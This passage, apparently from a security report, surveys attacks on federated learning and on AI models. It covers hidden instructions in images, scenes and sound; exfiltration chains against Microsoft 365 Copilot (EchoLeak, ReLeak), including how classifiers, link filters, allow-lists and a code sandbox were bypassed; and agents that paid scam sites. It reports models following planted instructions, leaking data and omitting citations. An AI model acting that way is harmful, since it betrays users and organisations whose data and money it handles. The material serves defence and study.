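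This improved the reconstructions by 10.14 decibels on CIFAR-10 and 7.83 on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. The squared error fell to roughly a tenth and a sixth of its previous level, respectively. The main tests used one picture and one training step and assumed that the server knew the label, but Badiya and colleagues report that the gains persisted with larger batches and more steps.

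The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Badiya and colleagues also call their server honest-but-curious, because it announces the design openly and sends every device the same one. They argue that devices would accept the extra values, which improve the model's performance. Under Valadi and colleagues' standard, a server may not modify the model to help an attack. In practice, the server's operator usually chooses the design, and a hospital receiving it cannot easily tell whether a component was added to improve accuracy or to spy.

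Attackers have an advantage with text that they lack with images, because a language model has a fixed vocabulary. They can test which tokens are consistent with the update, whereas image attacks must search possible pixel values. But Badiya and colleagues note that one such text method, DAGER, works under LoRA only if the number of tokens is no greater than the LoRA rank, which sets the size of the trained additions. At a rank of 16, the limit would be 16 tokens, or about a dozen words.

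Uncertainty about the risk can also hold back projects. Two Swedish healthcare providers piloted federated learning to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. After the country's privacy regulator warned that the model weights might expose patient information, the project went no further. It used tables of patient data, so Valadi and colleagues' results on images can't show whether the regulator was too cautious.

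### Secure aggregation, and how a dishonest server defeats it

The server needs only the sum of the updates, so a natural defence is to hide the individual ones with a cryptographic method called secure aggregation. Every pair of devices agrees on a secret random number, which one device adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. These numbers cancel when the server adds up the updates.

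Suppose Anna's update is 3, Ben's is 5 and Cara's is 4. Anna and Ben share the secret number 20, Anna and Cara share 7, and Ben and Cara share 11.

| Device | Update | Masks | Number sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 3 | + 20 + 7 | 30 |
| Ben | 5 | − 20 + 11 | −4 |
| Cara | 4 | − 7 − 11 | −14 |
| Total | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The server can compute the total, 12, but not Anna's update, 3. Real updates have millions of entries, and practical protocols also handle devices that disconnect partway through.

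Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, found a way round this without breaking the cryptography. Each device computes its update from a model that the server sends, so a dishonest server can influence the numbers before the devices mask them. It sends Anna the real model, and sends Ben and Cara a version in which every unit is switched off. Many networks use units that output zero whenever their input is negative, and while a unit is off, its weights have a gradient of zero. Ben and Cara then contribute 0 each, so the total is 3, which is Anna's update, and the server can try gradient inversion on it. The attack works equally well however many devices take part.

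Ben and Cara could notice that their gradients were zero, although Anna would see nothing wrong. Pasquini and colleagues therefore designed a less noticeable attack that switches off only a tiny part of the other devices' models, as little as two parameters. In Anna's model, the same part responds only if her data contains a particular picture. The server checks that part of the total to learn whether she has the picture. In tests on a small image classifier, the attack was about 99% accurate for batches of up to 128 pictures and over 96% accurate in the worst case. Its errors were false alarms, often caused by pictures similar to the target.

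This attacker has to be the organisation that runs the training, or somebody who has taken over its server. Unlike an honest-but-curious server, it must deliberately break the protocol, and it risks leaving evidence on the devices. A reputable company has good reasons not to try this. But secure aggregation is meant to protect users from the server, and users who fully trusted the server could send it their updates without that protection.

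### Checking the model and adding noise on the device

Sending different models to different devices stops working as an attack if the devices can check that they all received the same one. Each device can sign a short fingerprint of its model and send it to the others through the server, which can't alter a signed message undetected. This adds a round of communication, which is a burden when the devices are phones that often go offline.

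Pasquini and colleagues suggest a more efficient method that needs no extra round. Each device computes its masks from both the shared secret and the model it received. If Anna's model differs from Ben's, their masks no longer cancel and the server gets a meaningless total. Both methods require a trustworthy way for devices to learn each other's public keys, because a server that could invent devices could defeat either method. Neither method suits systems in which devices train on different versions of the model by design. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, still lists inconsistent models as a threat and recommends checking that devices' models match.

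Passing a consistency check doesn't show that the shared model is harmless. The server in Badiya and colleagues' experiments would pass, because it sends every device the same design.

Noise can protect an update even when the model is malicious, if each device adds it before sending anything. In some systems the server adds the noise after combining the updates, but a dishonest server can skip that step. Adding noise on the devices reduces accuracy much more than adding it on the server. If each of 10,000 devices adds enough noise to protect its own update, the noise in the total is √10,000, or 100, times as large as if the server had added that amount once.

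Each device can instead add a hundredth as much noise, so that the total after secure aggregation is back at the original level. Each device then depends on the others to add their share, and any that secretly work for the server can leave theirs out. If the server also sends inconsistent models, anything it learns despite the noise must have come from Anna.

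## Instructions placed in images, scenes and sound that models obey

A handwritten note may be enough to mislead a model that can read text in images. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI photographed an apple with a handwritten note saying "iPod" stuck to it, and the company's image encoder, CLIP, labelled the picture an iPod. They called this a typographic attack. CLIP could only give a wrong label, but newer models can treat writing in a picture as an instruction and follow it.

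### How CLIP learned to read

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* that many individual units inside CLIP respond to an idea in any form. OpenAI gives the example of a unit that responds to a photograph of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Another responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs, so adding dollar signs to a photograph of a poodle made CLIP label the dog a piggy bank, the technology site The Decoder reported. When the researchers wrote "iPod" eight times across a picture of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%, according to the 2021 paper.

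The cause lies in how CLIP learned. OpenAI trained it on pictures from the internet together with their captions. In each round, CLIP turns a batch of pictures and captions into vectors and has to work out which belong together. If vᵢ is the vector for picture i and tⱼ the vector for caption j, the probability it gives to that caption is

exp(s vᵢ · tⱼ) / Σₖ exp(s vᵢ · tₖ),

where k runs over all the captions in the batch and s is a scale factor. Training raises the probability of the right caption.

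Reading helps CLIP match images to captions. The caption of a book cover usually repeats the title, and the caption of a bakery photograph often includes the name over the door. Training does not penalise CLIP for giving the written word "apple" much the same vector as a picture of an apple. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first noticed that it was learning to read, and he suggested typographic attacks after the team found that it used text to classify pictures.

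To classify a picture, a user writes one caption for each class and CLIP picks the closest. Suppose s is 100 and a photograph of an apple has a similarity score of 0.27 with "a photo of an apple" and 0.20 with "a photo of an iPod". The formula then gives "apple" a probability of 99.9%. If a paper label lowers the first score to 0.25 and raises the second to 0.28, "iPod" gets 95%.

CLIP makes this mistake much less often when the captions are better worded, which suggests that its vector records both the apple and the piece of paper, and that a choice between two bare labels hides this.

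Researchers have also built defences into CLIP. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on typographic attacks against household robots, cites two, Defense-Prefix and Dyslexify. An encoder that is less sensitive to written text would suit a program that sorts holiday photographs but would be useless in an assistant that has to read an electricity bill.

### Hidden text in cancer images

Developers train the language models in chatbots to follow instructions, so a chatbot can also follow instructions written in a picture. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested whether such instructions could make chatbots miss a cancer. They collected images from 18 patients with confirmed malignant lesions, including liver scans, photographs of melanomas, endoscopy images and tissue slides. They asked four chatbots to describe the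 images, with and without an added instruction to report that the organ looked healthy. The table shows how often each chatbot missed the lesion.

| Model | No injection | With injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Across 594 attacks, Clusmann and colleagues report success rates from 33% for Claude 3 Opus to 67% for GPT-4o. They measure success by the rise in missed lesions, so a lesion the model would have missed anyway doesn't count. Most other injection studies count every case where the model does what the attacker wanted, and by that rule the rates would be higher.

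The researchers put the instruction in the typed prompt, in the image itself or in an image sent just before it. An instruction in the earlier image did less harm, possibly because the model had to write it out first, which gave its safeguards a chance to react. Some of the writing was too faint or too small for a person to notice easily, but this made little difference to GPT-4o or Reka Core. Faint writing was much less effective on the Claude models, where the miss rate fell from 69% to 14% for Claude 3 Opus and from 58% to 33% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models may have failed to read it, in which case a successor that reads faint text better would be more vulnerable. The results can also vary a lot with only 18 patients, and Claude 3 Opus missed far more with no attack at all (35%) than with faint writing (14%).

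The attacker has to alter the image before it reaches the model. This could happen on the discs that patients often bring from outside practices, or through a malicious browser extension that changes what a doctor sends, which Clusmann and colleagues also mention. All the lesions in their study were obvious, so a doctor who looked at the image would probably have caught the model's error. The attack is dangerous mainly when the model's report is used without a doctor checking the image. Every image showed a cancer, so the study can't show how easily an attacker could make a model report a disease that isn't there. Two of the study's researchers later worked on *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026), which examines the same threat in surgery.

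### Printed sheets under a robot's camera

A robot's camera can capture any writing in the room. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (2026), Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues at the Singapore University of Technology and Design laid printed sheets on a table under a robot arm's camera. The table also held plastic fruit and vegetables and three baskets, blue for fruit, green for vegetables and red for everything else. Each model received an overhead photograph and a command to put a piece of fruit in the blue basket, and had to reply with an item, a basket and a list of steps. The arm never moved, so the experiment tested only the models' plans.

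The researchers tested 20 hostile sheets, five of each kind. The first kind looked like ordinary workplace labels, the second gave a new sorting rule, the third was written as if it had the authority of the system, an operator or a safety procedure, and the fourth directly contradicted the command. The researchers used three arrangements of the table and three wordings of the command, and repeated every combination ten times. With a friendly but irrelevant sheet as a control, this came to 5,670 trials. The results table gives the attack success rate for each kind of sheet, averaged over the three wordings.

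| Kind of sheet | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary label | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| New sorting rule | 6.7% | 12.7% | 2.0% |
| Claim of authority | 72.2% | 70.0% | 10.7% |
| Contradiction | 29.1% | 34.9% | 7.3% |
| All sheets | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |

The bottom row understates the danger, because an attacker wouldn't use the labels. The most effective single sheet, which claimed to be an operator's override, succeeded in 80% of trials on average across the three models. It must therefore have worked at least 40% of the time on Qwen, even if it worked every time on GPT-4o and Gemini.

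Sheets with a new sorting rule worked only when the operator's command had stated a sorting rule of its own. They then succeeded 38% of the time on Gemini, 20% on GPT-4o and 6% on Qwen. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that the sheets worked in these cases because there was already a rule to overwrite. Writing out the rules to make a robot more reliable may therefore also make it easier to hijack.

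The models read the sheet correctly. In 99.9% of the 1,105 successful attacks, the model's written reasoning mentioned the sheet, and in the examples the researchers print, the model treats it as overriding the command. This fits the finding by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell that models judge where an instruction comes from partly by its style. A sheet that names a safety protocol looks like something the system might issue.

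Samarakoon and colleagues attribute Qwen's low rate to inattention and warn that a more eye-catching sheet might fool it. Their figures only partly support this explanation. The figures imply that Qwen's reasoning mentioned the sheet in about 24% of attack trials, compared with 35% for GPT-4o and 50% for Gemini. But when its reasoning did mention the sheet, Qwen complied only about a fifth of the time, compared with 58% for Gemini and 77% for GPT-4o. These shares are rough because a keyword search sorted the reasoning, but Qwen seems to have rejected many of the sheets it noticed.

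All three models are now old. The attack itself needs no technical skill, though, and signed camera images don't stop it.

### Pictures the user never sees

Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) shows that the model may receive a different picture from the one on the user's screen. The user therefore can't always find the writing by looking closely, which was possible with the hospital's scans and the robot's table.

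Many products shrink large pictures before passing them to the model. Each pixel y of the small picture is a weighted average of pixels in the large one,

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where the weights add up to 1 but can be very uneven. The crudest method gives one pixel a weight of 1 and ignores its neighbours. If it shrinks a picture to a quarter of its width and height, it keeps one pixel in 16. Someone who changes only those pixels has altered about 6% of the large picture, but has complete control of the small one. Smoother methods use more pixels, though some still count for much more than others.

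Trail of Bits, a security company, hid instructions in pictures so that the text became legible only when the pictures were shrunk. In its most serious demonstration, a user gave a harmless-looking picture to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, which then sent data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address. The assistant reached the calendar through Zapier, a service that links apps, and was configured to approve every action without asking the user. The attack also worked on Gemini's website and programming interface, on Google Assistant on an Android phone, and on a product from another company, Genspark. The problem was particularly bad in Vertex AI Studio, Google's tool for developers, because it displayed the original picture while the model worked from the shrunken one.

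These demonstrations include no success rates, and the attacker has to match the picture to the method each product uses to shrink images. The gap they exploit extends beyond pictures. *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), a Black Hat Europe talk on the same attack, also covers how audio is converted before it reaches a model.

An agent may also fetch pictures that no person opens. In July 2026, the AI security vendor DeepKeep announced the InkJect attack. According to IT-Online, the attacker puts instructions in a picture and leaves it in a public code repository, and an agent reads it when a developer refers to that repository in a programming task. In one test, a developer asked for a simple information page, and the model silently added a login system with administrator credentials that would have given an attacker control of the site. DeepKeep lists GPT-5.2,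 GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 as vulnerable. It also claims that instructions in a picture can work on models that would flag and refuse a text-based attack.

The claim about InkJect comes from DeepKeep, a vendor whose products address the problem. DeepKeep says that success varied between models but gives no rates, so readers can't tell whether InkJect works almost every time or once in a hundred. The mechanism is plausible because older models readily obeyed writing in scans and on tables. DeepKeep reported its findings to OpenAI and Anthropic.

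Attackers could also try to encode an instruction as faint noise, as researchers did with image jailbreaks. Published success rates for noise that works across many pictures and questions often fall between 60% and 80%. *VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) argues that these rates combine two different events: the noise changing the model's answer, and the answer containing what the attacker wanted. If the noise makes an assistant garble a summary of the user's calendar, the answer has changed but the attacker has gained nothing. Written text is much better suited than noise to giving a model a precise order.

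### A second voice in the room

A microphone picks up whatever people say nearby, so an attacker may not need to get a file to the user. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a stranger plays an instruction while the user is talking to a voice agent. They paired ordinary commands with hostile ones and disguised the hostile voice in ten ways, such as raising it above the range of human hearing, making it resemble background noise, or using a dialect or foreign language. They gave the mixed recordings to 11 models and had another model judge, from each agent's replies and tool calls, which command it had followed.

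On average, the agents followed the stranger's command 49% of the time, but the rate varied widely with the disguise. One of the ultrasonic versions succeeded 82% of the time and the foreign-language version 72%, while the whispered version succeeded less than 6% of the time.

Gemini 3 Pro was the most vulnerable model, at 69%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the least, at 27%. Flash-Lite's result is less impressive than it looks, because it completed only 42% of ordinary commands without an attack. Liu and colleagues suggest that models that process audio better are also more sensitive to hostile instructions. But this can't fully explain the results, because Qwen3-Omni-Flash completed 93.5% of ordinary commands, about the same as Gemini 3 Pro's 93%, yet followed the stranger only 45% of the time.

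These rates come from recordings mixed on a computer and tested in a sandbox where the tool calls had no real effect. When the researchers played the attacks through the air, the ultrasonic versions weakened noticeably with distance, while the speech-like disguises, such as a foreign language, held up better beyond two metres. An attacker near the user in a café would probably do best with an instruction that the user can hear but doesn't understand.

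### Teaching a model whose instructions count

The most direct remedy is to train models to rank instructions by their source. The developer's instructions usually come first and the user's second, and the model should treat anything it finds in a web page, file or picture only as information. Training examples include conflicting instructions from different sources. For example, a tenant might ask how much is due on an electricity bill whose small print contains a different instruction, and the model gets a reward only if it answers "84 pounds".

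The model has to learn to give any text in an image lower priority than the user's words, even when that text looks like a system message.

A blanket rule against obeying text in images would go too far. Someone who photographs a recipe and asks a kitchen robot to follow it wants the robot to obey that text. The model has to judge whether the user has authorized it to follow the text, which is easier for a recipe than for a long document the user hasn't read.

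The training also depends on a good supply of attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) introduces a model that finds attacks, including prompt injections. The company trained it partly because its latest models had already reached the top of common robustness tests. GPT-Red learned by self-play, in which an attacker and a defender improve by training against each other. As with the adversarial training of image classifiers, the defender probably learns to resist only the kinds of attack that the attacker finds.

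A warning in the prompt is a simpler substitute. When Samarakoon and colleagues told the models to ignore any written instructions in the scene, the attacks' overall success rate fell from 29.4% to 0.3% on Gemini and from 5.0% to zero on Qwen, but only from 27.0% to 6.7% on GPT-4o. Even with the warning, two sheets that ruled out the blue basket succeeded every time on GPT-4o when the command stated the sorting rule.

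### Checking the picture, the sound and the plan

Trail of Bits recommends that products stop shrinking pictures and instead limit the size of uploads. If a product has to alter a picture, it should show the user exactly what the model will receive. The preview helps only if the user looks at it and can see the writing, so it wouldn't reliably expose the faint text in the cancer images. It also doesn't help with pictures that an agent fetches by itself.

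Optical character recognition (OCR) can find the writing in a picture, and a filter can then check it for instructions or paint over it. Samarakoon and colleagues painted over all the text in their photographs, and none of 5,400 attacks succeeded. But their sheets were plain print, and nobody tried to get writing past the OCR. DeepKeep says it got text past OCR scanners by skewing the letters or distorting their perspective, and that the models could still read it. If that is right, a filter has to read at least as well as the model it protects. Painting over all text also prevents a robot from telling medicine bottles apart by their labels.

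Another defense is to check the model's answer. In the robot study, a separate call to the same model received the photograph, the original command and the proposed plan, and checked whether the plan followed the command. This reduced the attack's success rate to 4.1% on GPT-4o, 2.9% on Gemini and zero on Qwen. Clusmann and colleagues tried a similar defense with the cancer images, using a second copy of the chatbot to check for malicious content, but it didn't help on Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core.

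The difference may come from what each checker could compare the model's output with. "Put a banana in the blue basket" rules out the green one, so a wrong plan is easy to spot. "Describe this image" fits both a healthy liver and a diseased one. The supervisor in the medical study also read the same hidden instruction as the first model. Checking the image again seems to help most when the user's command already determines the right answer. The only measure that clearly helped in the medical study was asking the model to behave ethically, and it worked only on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where successful attacks fell from 64.8% to 27.8% of scenarios.

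For sound, Liu and colleagues built a filter that separates overlapping voices, checks whether they belong to the same speaker, and transcribes the weaker one to see if it contains a command. It reduced the average success rate of their ten attacks from 49% to about 14%. False alarms varied widely with background noise. The filter flagged none of 200 harmless commands in a public station, but 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in a meeting room where several people were talking. An office would soon turn it off, or replace the block with a question, such as whether the user gave the command. The researchers acknowledge that a clone of the user's voice could get past the speaker check.

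### Success rates on recent models

Developers now publish prompt injection test results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, and The Decoder reports figures from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Sol as the share of attacks that failed, which the table converts to success rates.

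| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical screen, one attempt | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical screen, within 200 attempts | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Browser, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | General test by Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol, October 2026 | Direct attacks | 0.01% |
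| GPT-6 Sol | Attacks in outside content | 2.87% |

The two screen results for Opus 4.6 were measured without extra safeguards. Adding them lowered the success rate within 200 attempts to 57.1%. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, eight attempts would reach 79%, and 200 would almost always succeed. The measured rate for 200 attempts is much lower, so some attacks must have failed consistently while others succeeded early. An attacker who fails ten times is therefore better off changing the attack than repeating it.

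Opus 5 is a clear improvement on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, against which attacks succeeded 5.5% of the time in the same general test by Gray Swan, an AI security company. Zero successes in 129 scenarios are still compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3% on similar scenarios, and attackers can also try different ones. For GPT-6 Sol, an attack placed in outside content was nearly 300 times as likely to succeed as a direct one. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier OpenAI model.

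None of these success rates measures attacks through pictures or sound alone. The screen test comes closest, because an agent operating a graphical screen normally works from screenshots and so reads hostile text as part of a picture. That may be one reason Opus 4.6 did so much worse there than in coding, although the two settings differ in other ways. A browser agent can read a page's underlying text as well as its appearance, so the zero for Opus 5 in the browser test doesn't show how it would respond to hostile text on a printed sheet on a table.

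An independent comparison from December 2026 found that models differ widely in how often attacks succeed. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, with Anthropic's models close behind, but Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A company that builds an agent on an open model can't assume it will have protection close to that shown in the table. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter warned that attackers increasingly use long, code-like passages that models treat as genuine instructions, much as GPT-4o and Gemini deferred to official-looking sheets of paper.

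Developers could measure the missing rates for images and audio by repeating their text injections in both forms. This would also test DeepKeep's claim that an instruction that fails as text can succeed as an image.

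## Zero-click data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025 and 2026

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their organisation's records. If an employee asks about parental leave, Copilot searches their mailbox, stored documents and Teams chats, and a language model writes an answer from the results. Only employees can use Copilot, but anyone can put text into its search results by emailing an employee.

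In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security, an AI security company, found that such an email could make Copilot send private data to an outsider, a flaw they named EchoLeak. In December 2026 the same team, by then part of Cato Networks, published three more attacks with the same aim under the name ReLeak. All four are zero-click attacks, meaning the victim doesn't have to open the email, follow a link or approve anything. But the email has no effect until the victim uses Copilot and Copilot retrieves it.

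*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, discovered in February 2024, in which a phishing email made the assistant search the inbox and hide what it found inside a link in its answer. Unlike the zero-click attacks, this one sent the data out only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July.

### EchoLeak, from the email to the outside server

Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains how his team bypassed Microsoft's safeguards one after another. The first was a set of classifiers meant to detect prompt injections before text reaches the model. The team wrote the instructions as if they were meant for the employee and never mentioned an AI, so there was little to distinguish them from the instructions that fill ordinary office email.

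Copilot then had to pick out the email when the employee asked a question. Search systems of this kind often turn the question and each piece of stored text into vectors, q and c, and retrieve the pieces with the highest similarity,

q · c / (‖q‖ ‖c‖).

A short email closely matches only a few questions. But if the system splits a long email into pieces, only the piece that best matches the question has to rank highly. The team therefore wrote one long email that covered many workplace subjects and repeated the instructions under each. Ravia didn't know how Copilot's search worked. He reports that questions on various topics retrieved the email, but he gives no retrieval rate. No safeguard failed at this step, because the search was meant to find relevant text and treated outside email as a legitimate source.

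The model's context now held both the attacker's email and the company's private information. The email contained an instruction to put the most sensitive item into a web address on the attacker's server. The attacker didn't need to know what secrets the company had, since the model would select one. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from outside the organisation makes the model use internal data without the user's consent. He compares it to a program with few privileges getting a more privileged program to open files on its behalf. In his view, no publicly available guardrail covered this step.

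The next safeguard deleted links to outside websites from Copilot's answers before the user could click them, but it recognised only the usual way of writing a link and missed some less common ones. It missed images written in those ways too, and a browser fetches images without a click.

The browser had its own protection, a content security policy, which lists the places from which a page may load images. Copilot's list had about 30 entries, mostly Microsoft services, and the attacker's server wasn't among them. But some of the listed services would fetch any address they were given. The researchers first found a route through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, but it worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. They then found a route through Teams that needed no invitation. The browser contacted Teams, which the policy allowed, and Teams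 contacted the attacker's server with the secret in the address.

Copilot also normally cites its sources, which might have alerted the user to a strange email. The email contained a bureaucratic reason for not citing it, and Copilot left the email out.

Microsoft's public record of the flaw, reproduced in Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. The US National Vulnerability Database rates it at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both entries list the attacker as needing no account and no action by the victim. Ravia writes that, as far as his team knows, no setting that a company's administrators could change would have prevented the attack.

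### What Microsoft fixed before ReLeak

Microsoft took nearly five months to fix the flaw. According to Kundu's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent*, the company first tried, without success, to block the attack's paths in each affected app. It had a fix ready in April 2025 but held it back after its engineers found related flaws in May. The fix had reached customers by 11 June (Willison, 2025).

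A year later the security company Varonis found another chain. It could steal login codes, emails and meeting details, according to Taler (2026) in *SearchLeak*. This one required the victim to click a malicious link, which opened Copilot with a search request already filled in. SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* explains that Copilot displayed its answer piece by piece, and an image in it could load before the software had made the text safe. Bing, Microsoft's search engine, then fetched the image's address for the attacker. Microsoft fixed this chain too.

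### Three new exits

Simonovich announced the latest three attacks in *ReLeak* (2026) on 3 December. The team had used AI agents to write and test the malicious emails. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) describes three ways to get the data out.

The first attack resembled EchoLeak. Copilot put confidential information into an image's address, and Bing fetched the image. TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) names Teams instead, but Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* and Infosecurity Magazine both name Bing.

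In the second, Copilot created a document containing such an address and saved it to the company's online storage. Then a Microsoft service that processes stored files in the background visited the address. The team made this work with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. The service runs on its own schedule, so the data could leave after the employee had closed the chat.

The third used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs Python programs in a sealed-off environment called a sandbox. According to Microsoft's documentation, the sandbox blocked outgoing traffic. But TechRadar reports that the sandbox relied on settings that directed programs to use an intermediary, and that an attacker could make Copilot remove those settings and connect to the internet directly.

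The table compares these attacks with the earlier ones.

| Attack | What the victim had to do | What contacted the attacker's server | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 flaw | Click a link in the answer | The victim's browser | July 2024 |
| EchoLeak | Use Copilot normally | Teams | June 2025 |
| SearchLeak | Click a malicious link | Bing | 2026 |
| ReLeak, images | Use Copilot normally | Bing | 15 November 2026 |
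| ReLeak, documents | Use Copilot normally | A background file service | 11 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, code | Use Copilot normally | The code sandbox | 17 September 2026 |

Between 2025 and 2026, the ways of getting data out of Copilot changed more than the way of getting malicious instructions in. According to Cato's report, quoted by TechRadar, Copilot refused a direct instruction but followed the same instruction when the email presented it as a routine business requirement. Refusing the direct version is some progress. But EchoLeak's email had also passed as ordinary office business, so a slightly different form of the 2025 disguise still worked in 2026.

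Blocking one route for stolen data helps little if others remain, and an allow-list can leave more routes open than it appears to. The list controls which server the browser contacts, but not what that server does next. If one approved service will fetch any address on request, the list in effect allows every address on the internet. Bing was already on the list that Ravia published in 2025, and two of the 2026 attacks used it. Ravia's account shows that the list was in place before EchoLeak and that EchoLeak got round it, although TechRadar describes the list as Microsoft's response to that attack. The other two ReLeak attacks didn't need the browser, so no browser policy could have stopped them.

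Cato concludes that Microsoft has made "too little progress" since EchoLeak. Cato sells protection for AI systems, so it has a reason to be harsh. Microsoft did respond faster this time. The team reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, and even the slowest repair took at most 109 days. But a year after the first attack, one investigation still found three separate ways to get data out, so these are probably not the last.

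### Why nobody may have noticed a theft

Microsoft has said that EchoLeak affected no customers, and Cato knows of none affected by ReLeak. But a victim would have had trouble noticing, because companies usually look for stolen data in the traffic leaving their own computers, and in most of these attacks the last request came from Microsoft's servers.

ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT reported in June 2025, shows the same difficulty. It targeted Deep Research, a feature that browses the web and can read a user's Gmail. An email with hidden instructions made the agent find sensitive messages and visit a web address that contained them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the visit came from the provider's own servers, so it might not appear in the user's browser or the employer's monitoring. The provider has the best records in cases like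 these, and outsiders mostly have to trust its search of them. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, traces such thefts to three conditions: the agent can read private data, it takes in content that an attacker may have written, and it can communicate externally in a way that could carry data out. Copilot met all three because it had access to company files, read incoming email, and could send data out through fetched addresses.

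Willison lists 17 reports of this kind of flaw, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023 and including products from Google, Slack and Anthropic. The companies fixed nearly all of the flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could be sent out. That is a sensible first repair, because the other two conditions are often the reason people want the product. An email assistant, for example, is of little use if it can't read private messages or mail from strangers.

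Even this repair is unavailable to people who assemble their own agents. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, makes it easy to combine a mailbox from one company with a web browser from another. Each tool may be safe alone, but neither company controls the combination. GitHub's official connector met all three conditions by itself, because it could open private code, publish proposed changes and read public bug reports, which anyone can write.

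Willison is "deeply suspicious" of products advertised as catching 95% of injections. If an attacker sends one email to each of a company's 1,000 employees, such a filter misses 50, any one of which may be enough for the attack to succeed.

### A three-dollar licence key

An attacker who wants money rather than data doesn't need all three conditions. In July 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported that the security company Zscaler had found two live websites built to mislead AI agents. The attackers had pushed the sites up the search rankings and hidden instructions in parts of the pages that people don't see.

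One site posed as documentation for a Python software library. It told any agent working on a programming task that fixing an error required a $3 licence key, then guided the agent through a cryptocurrency payment to the attacker. Zscaler built an agent and ran it on the site with 26 different models. Four made the payment, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini.

The other site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and included instructions for agents to treat it as the authoritative site. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified it as legitimate when they had nothing to compare it with. No model made this error when Zscaler also supplied the real site, so a list of verified addresses might prevent such mistakes with little effort.

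Four in 26 is about 15%, but that rate comes from one scam in one company's sandbox, so it is weak evidence of how often agents in general would pay. The setup matters more than the rate, because the scam needed untrusted content and a tool that could spend money, and it would have worked on an agent with no access to private files. Willison's conditions cover data theft, so an agent that doesn't meet all three can still do harm if it can pay, delete or publish.

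### Limits on what Copilot can read

Access to private data, the first of Willison's conditions, is the easiest to reduce but the hardest to remove entirely. Microsoft says that Copilot reads only what the user already has permission to view, but People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees* notes that old sharing settings, public links and overly broad groups often give employees access to far more than anyone intended. Before Copilot, a badly shared salary file might have sat unread because nobody knew where to look. Copilot can find it in seconds, whether prompted by a curious colleague or by an attacker's email.

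Removing unnecessary permissions limits how much one successful attack can take, but it can't prevent the attack, since an employee who works on a merger has to be able to read the merger documents. Labels aren't fully reliable either. Microsoft has acknowledged a fault that let Copilot summarise emails marked confidential in users' sent and draft folders, despite policies meant to prevent it.

Michael Bargury, co-founder of the AI security company Zenity, thinks attempts to keep sensitive data away from agents will fail. He would rather assume that agents will find the data and focus on detecting misuse quickly. Detection is useful, but a single web request can leak a secret, and the leak can't be undone. Good permissions at least limit how much an attacker can steal before anyone responds to an alert.

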